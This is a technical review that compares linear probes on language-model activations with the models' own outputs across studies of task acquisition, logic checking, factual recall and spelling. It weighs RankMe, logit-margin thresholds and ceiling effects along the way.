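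Every task has three levels of difficulty. For example, sorting problems have three, five or eight numbers, and addition problems range from one-digit to three-digit numbers. The model receives the task's name and the problem, then generates the answer one character at a time from a 41-character vocabulary.

Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that, and tested each one on 1,000 examples of every task at every level. A model acquires a task at the first step where its accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. Of the 144 combinations of task, level and model, 142 met this standard. Both exceptions involved multiplying two-digit numbers. The 405K model never reached 50% on that task, and the 151M run stopped at step 18,000, before the other models had learned it. The next table gives the acquisition steps for seven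 of the tasks at the middle level.

| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Comparison | 400 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Parity | 900 | 900 | 3,700 | 2,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
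| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

Billa calls addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication hard and the other tasks easy. The largest model learned the hard tasks in about half as many steps as the smallest. Size may help more than this, because the three larger models trained at a third of the smaller models' peak learning rate. There was one run per size, so some of the differences between neighbouring columns could be due to chance.

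The parity results are doubtful because the 50% threshold is no higher than chance. A model that has learned only to write ODD or EVEN is right about half the time, and will eventually pass the threshold by luck. The acquisition steps for parity rise and fall with no relation to model size, as one would expect if luck were involved. Billa reports that the main results hold at other thresholds, but parity may be harder than its label implies.

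### The probe's lead over the written answer

At each checkpoint, Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model and collected the last layer's activations at the answer positions. Billa then trained a linear probe on 80% of this data to predict the correct next character and tested it on the rest. The probe could recover correct characters at checkpoints where the model could not yet do the task.

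Probes on other layers found this information mostly in the layers nearest the output. In the binding study, by contrast, most of the probe's advantage had gone by the last layer. A lead at the last layer suggests that the gap between probe and model arises in the model's output layer. In these models, the output layer is less flexible than a newly trained probe because it has to use the same vectors that represent the characters at the input. It also serves all eight tasks, while each probe learns only one, so a probe for addition doesn't have to handle letters.

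The size of the lead is hard to interpret because the probe's score is the share of characters it gets right, while the model's is the share of complete answers it gets right. Suppose a model sorting eight numbers picks the right one 90% of the time at each place. If its errors are independent, it will get the whole list right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which is too low to count as acquisition. A probe no more accurate than the model at each place would score 0.90, so the comparison would show a lead of 0.47 when there is none. Answers get longer from level to level in most of the tasks, so this artefact grows with difficulty, as a real lead might.

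Comparison has a related problem. The possible answers are LESS, EQUAL and GREATER, so only the first letter depends on the numbers, and a probe could predict the other six letters of GREATER from spelling alone.

Billa compares the probe with complete answers at five of the six sizes. The results support the claim that the last layer contains parts of the answer before the model can produce all of it. Testing whether the lead shrinks with size would also require scoring the output character by character.

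### RankMe: counting the dimensions in use

Most of the evidence on timing comes from RankMe, which is not a probe and needs no labels. It estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively occupies. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed it as a way to judge image models without labelled data. To calculate it, one stacks the activation vectors into a table with one row per example and finds the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Each value is then divided by their sum:

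pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If all four singular values are equal, each pᵢ is 0.25 and RankMe is 4. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and RankMe is 2.56. The ordinary rank of a table, which counts the singular values above zero, is 4 in both cases. Rounding errors can also raise the ordinary rank by turning a zero into a tiny positive number.

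*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the name RankMe for a slightly different quantity. It applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values when the data are centred. The second example would then give 1.33 instead of 2.56, so RankMe values from the two papers are not comparable. Garrido and colleagues recommend comparing only runs of the same method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

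RankMe falls when a model's activations for a set of addition problems become concentrated in fewer directions, but a fall does not show that the activations encode the sums. Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from the activations of Pythia-6.9B, and its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, barely changed (0.896 to 0.893). When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.202. The directions that contribute most to RankMe therefore contributed little to the model's accuracy, whereas a probe can use a weak direction if it separates the labels well.

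In all of Billa's models, RankMe fell sharply on every task during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Li and colleagues found a similar early collapse in Pythia and OLMo models while the learning rate was still rising. At that stage, the Pythia and OLMo models wrote repetitive text unrelated to the context. Their activations later spread into more dimensions and then contracted again.

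For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2.0 at every size, while for multiplication its lowest value was higher in larger models. Billa suggests that the minimum reflects how many dimensions a task needs, and cites work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. That work found wave-like components in how the network represented numbers, and measures based on them changed before the network could generalise. Two such components are enough to place numbers on a circle, which suits modular arithmetic. But RankMe reached its minimum thousands of steps before most of Billa's models could do modular arithmetic at the middle level, so a value near 2 at that point could equally come from a model that treats nearly all the problems alike.

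### How much of the pattern follows from the definitions

The collapse came before acquisition on the hard tasks at every size tested. The models learned the easy tasks so early that the two events overlapped and no lead was visible. Billa concludes that a lead is visible only when a task is difficult relative to the model's capacity.

Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. The paper classes tasks as easy or hard by when the models learned them relative to the early reorganisation, so a collapse within the first 1,000 steps necessarily precedes a hard task learned thousands of steps into training. The learning-rate warm-up also ends, at step 1,000, before any model in the table learns a hard task, but its end gives no information about when or whether a model will learn one. Two other geometric measures also preceded the learning of every hard task in the smallest model, although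 Billa considers them too noisy to use for monitoring.

An earlier version of the paper counted sorting as a hard task and reported that the collapse came first on three of four hard tasks (75%) in the 7.4M and 25.2M models. The current version counts sorting as easy and reports 100%. The reclassification may explain part of the increase, but the measured acquisition steps also changed. In the earlier version, the 405K model learned to sort five numbers at step 9,000 and to multiply two-digit numbers at step 44,500. In the current version, it learns to sort at step 1,100 and never learns to multiply.

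A useful warning sign should also be absent when the model is not about to gain an ability. RankMe collapsed on multiplication even in the 405K model, which never learned the hardest level. The depth of the collapse also doesn't predict which task the model will learn next. In the earlier version, Billa looked at pairs of tasks that models of different sizes learned in opposite orders, and RankMe predicted the change of order only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

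Other studies of geometry in training found no lead. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model to predict line breaks. The formation of an internal character count drove a sudden change, which occurred at the same time as the model became accurate. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (2025) also reports geometric shifts that coincide with rising accuracy. On Billa's account, a task that is easy for the model would produce this result. A measure that follows the mechanism behind the answer more closely than RankMe does would also produce it.

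### Fixed tasks and tasks that grow with the model

Even with these reservations, the acquisition steps show that the lead shrinks when the task stays fixed and the model grows. The collapse happened within the same range of steps at every size, but larger models acquired the task earlier. The next table calculates the lead for modular arithmetic in the 405K and 85M models, for a collapse anywhere between steps 200 and 1,000.

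| Test used | 405K learns at | 85M learns at | RankMe's lead, 405K | RankMe's lead, 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle level for both | 6,500 | 3,600 | 5,500–6,300 | 2,600–3,400 |
| Hardest level for both | 16,000 | 6,000 | 15,000–15,800 | 5,000–5,800 |
| Middle for 405K, hardest for 85M | 6,500 | 6,000 | 5,500–6,300 | 5,000–5,800 |

On either fixed test, the lead falls by half or more as the model grows. If the larger model gets the harder test, the lead hardly changes. An experimenter could therefore find that the lead shrinks with size or that it holds steady, depending on whether the test gets harder along with the models.

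These figures are for RankMe. A probe's lead would follow the same pattern only if model size shifted the point where the probe first succeeds less than the point where the output first succeeds. That seems plausible, but in the binding study, the probe and the output of one Pythia model began to improve at about the same time.

Difficulty is also easier to define here than in ordinary training, because all eight tasks appeared equally often. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions in which some small models could not reliably learn rare tasks, even with very long training. So a task may be hard because it takes many steps to calculate or because examples are scarce. Billa's experiments vary only the calculation, so they do not show whether a rare but simple task would produce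 the same lead.

### Accuracy or log-probability as the marker

The measured lead also depends on how the model's output is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because models are scored by accuracy, which can stay near zero while the probability of the right answer climbs steadily. Billa found the same pattern in these models, where the log probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%.

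When the log-probability midpoint marks acquisition, RankMe's lead becomes much less common as the models grow. The collapse in RankMe still came first in 100% of cases in the 405K model, but in only 22% in the 85M model. The table of acquisition steps may explain the difference. The 85M model reached 50% accuracy on middle-level modular arithmetic at step 3,600. A midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier would fall between steps 240 and 1,200, almost exactly when the collapse was taking place. For the 405K model, the range is 430 to 2,170, which leaves more room for the collapse to come first.

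Billa prefers accuracy because the models usually scored between 0% and 15% when log-probability crossed its midpoint, so they could not yet do the task. A calculation supports this. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 41 characters gives the correct one a log-probability of −3.71, and a model that is certain of it gives 0. The midpoint is −1.86, a probability of 0.16 per character, which makes the probability of a complete three-digit answer about 0.4%. Guessing among the ten digits already gives 0.10 per character, so crossing the midpoint may show little more than that the model has learned to answer in digits.

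Someone deciding whether to use a probe needs to know whether it provides anything that the output probabilities do not. The model's low accuracy cannot settle this. If the probe identifies the second digit of a sum while the model's own probability for that digit is rising, the output probabilities may give the same notice without access to the activations. Some of the probe's lead over accuracy could therefore also appear in the model's log-probabilities. Comparing the probe's and the model's log-probabilities for the same characters at the same checkpoint would show how much, and would also avoid comparing characters with complete answers.

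### One hard task on Pythia

Billa also looked for RankMe's lead in Pythia models of 160M, 410M and 2.8B parameters. These models were trained on deduplicated text, so the 2.8B model is not the standard one in which Xun found faulty checkpoints. Billa used seven sets of prompts covering abilities such as grammar, arithmetic, factual recall and simple deduction. The 2.8B model showed no lead on these easy benchmarks, but it did on a harder logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. On that task, the model reached 50% accuracy by the end of training, and Billa measured the geometric change about 49,000 steps before acquisition, a third of the training run.

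The easy deduction set, with problems such as "All dogs are animals. Rex is a dog", has only 26 items, so one answer changes its accuracy by almost four percentage points. The paper does not give the number of items in the harder task, so the precision of the 49,000-step figure is hard to judge. In the earlier version, RankMe reached its minimum by step 256 on all seven sets in the two smaller models. If the 2.8B model's gap starts from a similarly early minimum, its length mostly reflects how long the model took to learn the task.

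That earlier version reported no consistent lead for individual tasks on Pythia. RankMe lagged behind behaviour in the 160M model and gave mixed results in the 410M model, and the analysis of the 2.8B model covered only 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000. Billa attributed this to a mismatch between the test prompts and the training text. In the current version, which uses 72 checkpoints across the 2.8B model's training, Billa now attributes it to the tasks being too easy. The logical deduction problems were also an external test, so if the new gap is real, a mismatch alone does not prevent a lead.

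The evidence that difficulty sets the lead in Pythia comes from one hard task in one model. Running the same deduction problems on the 6.9B and 12B models would be a stronger test. If the lead depends on difficulty relative to the model's capacity, it should be shorter in those models and lengthen again on problems that are hard for them.

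## Checking logical conclusions with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B

Villuri and colleagues measured how much of a probe's lead over accuracy also appears in the model's own output probabilities, which Billa's experiments did not show. They tested finished models, scoring a probe, the logit margin, forced choice and free text on the same logic problems. Their main comparison uses Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B. At 0.6B, the probe was far ahead of the model's answers but had a much smaller lead over its logit margin. By 4B, the probe had almost no lead over the margin.

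### One valid and one altered conclusion

The problems come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which applies the same logical proofs to different topics, such as weather, education and sports. Villuri and colleagues used 30 proof structures, each applied to 20 topics, for a total of 600 English proofs. The model receives numbered premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES or NO as to whether the conclusion follows.

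Each proof supplies two trials, one with the valid conclusion and one with a version altered by a single change of meaning. In 527 of the 600 altered versions, the change reverses the conclusion, for instance by adding "not". The other 73 swap things mentioned in the conclusion. For example, if the valid conclusion is that the application builds successfully and the system marks the module as tested, the altered version says that the module builds successfully and the system marks the application as tested. Half of the 1,200 trials are valid, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

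The experimenters left each test structure out of both the probe's training and the choice of its layer, so the probe can't succeed by memorising what the conclusion of a particular proof looks like. It could still do well without checking any logic if the altered conclusions sound odd by themselves. To measure this, the experimenters trained another probe on the 0.6B model with the premises removed. Its AUROC was 0.817 overall, against 0.962 with the premises. It reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, but only 0.592 on conclusions that swap who does what, against 0.915 with the premises. The probe therefore does detect the logic, but a test made up mostly of negations overstates how well, because a probe can score highly on negations without seeing the premises.

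### A threshold in the wrong place

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 trials and to 503 further altered conclusions that the team generated by fixed rules. Reversing the two options in the prompt made no difference. These answers contain no information about validity, yet the probe's AUROC was 0.964 and the logit margin's was 0.887. The model scored YES above NO in every trial, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid.

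A small invented example shows how a good ranking can produce useless answers.

| Conclusion | Logit margin | Answer, threshold 0 | Answer, threshold 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Altered | 2.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.7 | YES | YES |
| Altered | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| Altered | 2.2 | YES | NO |
| Altered | 1.8 | YES | NO |

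The valid conclusion has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. All eight margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and gets four out of eight right. Raising the threshold from zero to 2.6 would give seven correct answers with the same margins. The average margin is 4.5 standard deviations above zero in this example, and it was 4.6 in the real model.

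For the real model, Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, as they had done with the probe. The threshold was about 2.93 every time, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. At a margin of 2.93, YES has about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO, so the corrected rule counts anything below that as a NO.

Subtracting the median margin worked just as well, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. If one case in a hundred were positive, a threshold at the median would still mark half as positive. The fitted threshold is also specific to the prompt. When the team reused a threshold for a different phrasing, accuracy was 0.77 to 0.83 if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 0.63 to 0.75 if the offsets were two standard deviations apart.

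Changing the prompt can also correct the offset. With four worked examples before each problem, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). When the 0.6B model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%. The probe's accuracy on the direct question was 89.8%, so the extra reasoning closed the gap without access to the activations.

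### The trend from 0.6B to 8B

The next table shows the results for the three sizes. The last row gives the two AUROCs as log-odds to check for a ceiling effect.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Forced choice with fitted threshold, accuracy | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
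| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | +0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | +0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | +0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |
| Probe minus margin, log-odds | 1.23 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Forced-choice accuracy rises with every step in size, but free-text accuracy falls between 4B and 8B because the 8B model is worse at following the answer format. It wrote 113 responses that contain neither YES nor NO, which count as errors, and its accuracy on the other 1,087 was 93.7%. An experimenter who had only the written answers would wrongly conclude that the output had fallen behind the probe again at 8B.

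At 8B, the improvement from 84.8% to 94.2% comes entirely from ignoring the free text, since forced choice with the ordinary threshold of zero already gives 94.3%. Villuri and colleagues present the improvement as a success for calibration, but the fitted threshold corrected a real problem only at 0.6B.

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks on both scales, which a ceiling effect alone would not produce, but it falls by only half in log-odds, compared with nine tenths on the other scale. The evidence for a trend is a single drop between 0.6B and 4B. The intervals at 4B and 8B overlap almost completely and barely exclude zero, and both probes score so close to perfect that a harder test might show a difference between them. The probes also read different positions. At 0.6B the probe reads the answer token, which is always YES and so reveals nothing. At 4B and 8B it reads the last token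 of the prompt, because the answer token would reveal the model's verdict. This difference probably matters little, since probes at both positions level off at 0.95 to 0.96 in the 0.6B model.

Even a small lead can be useful if the probe is right where the model is wrong. The 4B model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe had the right verdict on 52 of them. But the probe made 60 errors overall (95.0% accuracy), so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct 52 errors and introduce about 30 on trials the model got right.

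### Does the offset disappear in larger models?

Under the main prompt, the offset was a problem only in the smallest model, where it was present before fine-tuning. The 0.6B base model had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4B base model was almost centred and 91.4% accurate. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset is a property of small models and disappears with scale, although prompt wording can affect it.

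Their own results show that the disturbance can be large. They tested five models, including Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2, with different phrasings, answer words and orders of the options. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across these prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.022 when the team refitted the threshold for each prompt. The 4B model's 92.3% is therefore partly due to a favourable prompt.

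Recent tests of larger models also find strong preferences for one answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas with ten frontier models and found widespread biases from the form of the answer. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still have an extreme preference for yes or for no, depending on the model. Neither study trained probes, so their results don't bear on the probes' lead over the margin. They suggest, however, that the lead over yes/no answers could reappear in a large model if the prompt happens to bring out a strong preference for one answer.

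### Why the answer contains less than the activations

After the last layer, a forced choice takes two calculations:

m = (w_YES − w_NO)·h

answer = YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

Here h is the final activation vector, and w_YES and w_NO are the output layer's weights for the two answers. Each line uses only the result of the one before, so h determines m, and m determines the answer. Anyone who has the margin m can therefore use any method that judges validity from the answer, and anyone who has the activations can use any method based on the margin.

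The reverse does not hold, because many vectors give the same margin, and in the invented example eight different margins give the same answer. Villuri and colleagues base their proof on a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about successive losses of information like these.

The theorem compares the best possible predictors at each step, and a linear probe may not be the best possible. It also does not apply to comparisons between earlier and later layers when the observer can use only a linear classifier. The prompt contains everything needed to check the conclusion, but linear probes on the first layers of the 0.6B model had AUROCs of at most 0.60. By layer 16 they had reached 0.95. This is possible because, as *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains, a calculation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing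 power, as decrypting a message does. The probe at 0.6B reads layer 18, not the final vector, so its lead over the margin is an empirical result that the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem also does not cover the model's written reasoning, since every token the model writes goes back through all the layers.

How much information the yes/no margin loses depends on what one wants to know. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer identified the object's colour with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Accuracy was 0.14 using only the scores for Yes and No, just above the 0.12 expected by chance, but 0.84 using the 30 to 40 highest scores in the output. A probe's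 lead over the yes/no margin can therefore shrink or vanish when the probe is compared with a larger set of output scores.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

The argument leads to three diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
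| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

A developer has a strong reason to use a probe only when the model's verdict is concealed. If the margin already ranks the cases well, correcting the threshold is easier. On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part that corresponds to the 0.076 gap between the margin and the probe.

When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which is almost a perfect ranking in reverse. No threshold can fix this, but reversing the sign of the margin would, if there were enough labelled examples to reveal the problem. The team found such reversals in the larger models, so the probe's lead over this readout could seem to grow with model size.

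A test for hidden knowledge is useful only if it can also give a negative result, so the experiment included a maze problem that the model cannot do. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a list of moves such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the candidate conclusion states where it ends up. Each false position is the true end point of another list of the same length, so the candidate alone does not reveal whether it is false. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500.

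The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so both were close to chance. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This lead of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic problems, although both scores are much lower. As in Billa's experiments, the probe's advantage was clearest on a task that the model could only partly do.

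The maze results show that the probes do not score high without a signal to read. The model may still compute a verdict on the longer paths, but in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The 1.7B model's margin reached 0.799, and a corrected threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. The paper gives no probe score for that model and no maze results at 4B or 8B, so it is unknown whether the probes' lead on this harder task also shrinks with size.

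### When the model writes its own conclusion

All these results depend on a fixed answer format. Villuri and colleagues began with a more common design, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether that conclusion is correct. The probe seemed to work well until they compared it with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete.

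When a keyword match decided which answers were correct, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. The team then had two frontier language models judge the answers, and the share marked as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the 4B model's probe. Combining the visible features with the probe did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text.

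Other studies also find that simple features compete well with more elaborate methods. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length often detected false statements as well as more elaborate methods did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared a probe for errors on physics shortcuts with a score fitted to output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the test was too small to distinguish a useful lead from none.

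Activations sometimes improve predictions of whether an answer is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from the length of the text and the model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.731. Adding hidden states raised this to 0.797, and the interval for the increase (0.021 to 0.112) excludes zero. A probe for free text can therefore have a real lead, but establishing it requires a comparison with the visible answer. That comparison is needed at every model size, because larger models probably write fewer broken answers, which may make the visible features less useful.

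### A much larger gap for facts

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a larger lead for probes in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size to Qwen3-8B. They asked the models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, record labels and product makers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one for the same question.

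Three of the four scores came from the model's output: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's judgement when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a linear probe. On average, the probe's result was 40% higher than the best output score's.

In one of their examples, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer put three pairs in the right order, the model's own judgement five, and the probe all eight. The relative gap for this question is (8 − 5)/5, or 60%.

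A shifted threshold cannot explain these gaps, because the measure depends only on the order of the candidates. They are therefore best compared with the Qwen3 probe's relative lead over the margin, which is about 9% at 0.6B and about 1% at 4B and 8B. Differences in the task, the output scores and the models could all contribute to the contrast.

The logic problems contain everything needed for the answer, while a fact has to come from the model's memory. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this matters in *Masked by Consensus*. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. What a model remembers is partly specific to it, whereas other models' activations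 also reflect how difficult a mathematics problem is. The study shows how well a model's success can be predicted, not how well answers can be ranked, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

The baselines in *Inside-Out* may also have been weaker. The wrong candidates were answers the model itself had produced, so it tended to give them a high probability. In 64% of questions, the reference answer had not come up in 1,000 attempts, so its probability was very low. This puts the probability of generating an answer at a large disadvantage as a baseline. It affects the model's own judgement, which was the best output score throughout, less directly. But Gekhman and colleagues read that judgement from the letters A and B, and arbitrary letters reversed the margin of Qwen3-4B. The letters cannot have completely reversed the judgement in *Inside-Out*, since it did better than the other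 output scores, but they could have weakened it. Repeating the test with words such as YES and NO would show by how much.

The gap also varies between models. It averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for a Llama model of nearly the same size, so a trend within Qwen3 may not hold in other families.

The baseline probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A developer sampling answers would see no sign that the model had stored the fact. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that probes on 7B and 8B models identify correct options that the models do not choose. But that comparison uses accuracy, so a preference for certain options would add to the gap, as the preference for YES did in Qwen3-0.6B.

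*Inside-Out* tested only models of 7B to 9B, because it had to sample and mark so many answers, so it cannot show a trend with size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, covers a wider range of sizes but does not use probes. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this test, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Increasing a model's size improved encoding but not necessarily recall.

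Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions about it. Reasoning before answering also recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning unlocks facts that models effectively could not reach without it. Still, if larger models store more facts faster than they get better at recalling them, a probe's lead over direct answers could persist or even grow for facts while it shrinks for logic. Testing this would require comparing a probe with a well-chosen output score on the same factual questions, at several model sizes within one family.

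## Spelling, mythology and exam questions across model families

In Qwen3, the probe's lead over the logit margin had almost disappeared by 4B parameters, but that result comes from one family and one kind of problem. Across several families, the lead shrinks with model size on some tasks and grows on others. On a mythology test, the lead depends largely on whether the model has to write the answer or can pick it from a list.

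### Seven spelling tasks

Acharya and colleagues compared probes with forced choice in 16 open models from seven families, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to the 14B version of Phi-4. Each task has about 800 examples built from English words of three to nine letters. The prompt gives three solved examples and ends with an unfinished sentence such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. The team included the solved examples because the larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering without them. A probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. The model's answer is the highest-scoring of the 26 letters, or of the ten digits when the answer is a number.

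The next table shows the probe–output gap for seven tasks. r is the correlation between the gap and the logarithm of model size, from −1 (a steady decline) to 1 (a steady rise). The p-value is the share of random reshufflings of the model sizes that gave a correlation at least as strong.

| Task | Gap, three smallest models | Gap, three largest | r, raw gap | r, log-odds (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
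| Last letter | 0.424 | 0.013 | −0.81 | −0.31 (0.24) |
| Most frequent letter | 0.135 | 0.076 | −0.41 | −0.31 (0.25) |
| Word length | 0.237 | 0.039 | −0.63 | −0.65 (0.005) |
| Letter at a given position | 0.029 | −0.004 | −0.29 | −0.30 (0.25) |
| Letter before a given letter | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 0.58 (0.019) |
| How often a letter occurs | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.06 | 0.04 (0.87) |
| Number of different letters | 0.139 | 0.148 | −0.06 | −0.28 (0.31) |

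On the last-letter task, the gap between probe and output falls from about 340 words in 800 to about ten. In the largest models, though, the probe scores between 0.99 and 1.00, which suggests a ceiling effect. When the probe scores 0.995 and the output 0.982, the difference is only 0.013, but the probe's odds of being right are still about 3.6 times the output's. The team had decided in advance to claim that the gap narrowed only if the log-odds correlation had a magnitude of at least 0.4 and a p-value below 0.05. The correlation met neither threshold, so they dropped the claim.

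Dropping the claim does not show that the gap is constant. With 16 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.22, even if we assume the models are independent, so the gap could still narrow strongly. Scores this close to 1 also make the log-odds unreliable.

Word length is the best candidate for a real narrowing, because its gap shrinks about equally clearly on both scales. None of the log-odds trends survives the team's correction for multiple tests, but the result for word length depends on which tests are included. The team used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They applied it to 21 correlations, including a set for the ten models without post-training (further training on instructions and conversations). This raises word length's p-value from 0.005 to about 0.09. Correcting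 for only the seven log-odds correlations would give about 0.035, below the usual limit of 0.05. The growing gap on the letter-before task is not significant under either correction.

The tasks may show different trends because the models are at a different stage of progress on each one. On a fixed task, the gap between the probe and the output is zero when both perform at chance and when both are perfect. If the probe improves first, the gap widens and then narrows as models grow, so the trend depends on which part of that curve the available sizes cover. The last-letter task would be near the end of the curve and the letter-before task near the beginning.

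Identifying the letter at a given position does not fit this account. The gap between the probe and the output is close to zero at every model size, although even the best probe had an accuracy of only 0.67. The two seem to improve together on this task.

### What the word alone gives away

The word-only baseline of Acharya and colleagues is the best of several classifiers that are given the word's length, which letters it contains (but not their order) and any letter named in the question. On the last-letter task, this baseline had an accuracy of 0.55, against 0.15 for always giving the most common answer. A probe that scores 0.60 on this task has therefore detected very little in the model.

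Two probes that had seemed successful beat the word-only baseline in only a few models. In the first version of the counting task, the probe beat always guessing the most common answer, but it beat the word-only baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. The team had included many items where a letter occurs three times, which requires a long word, so length alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.44. The task of counting different letters had a similar flaw, and its probe beat the baseline in three models.

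Balancing the word lengths did not solve the problem. The baseline for the counting task remained at 0.61, for two reasons:

- About half of the items with three occurrences asked about the letter "e", so the queried letter gave the count away.
- A word with no repeated letter can only have a count of one.

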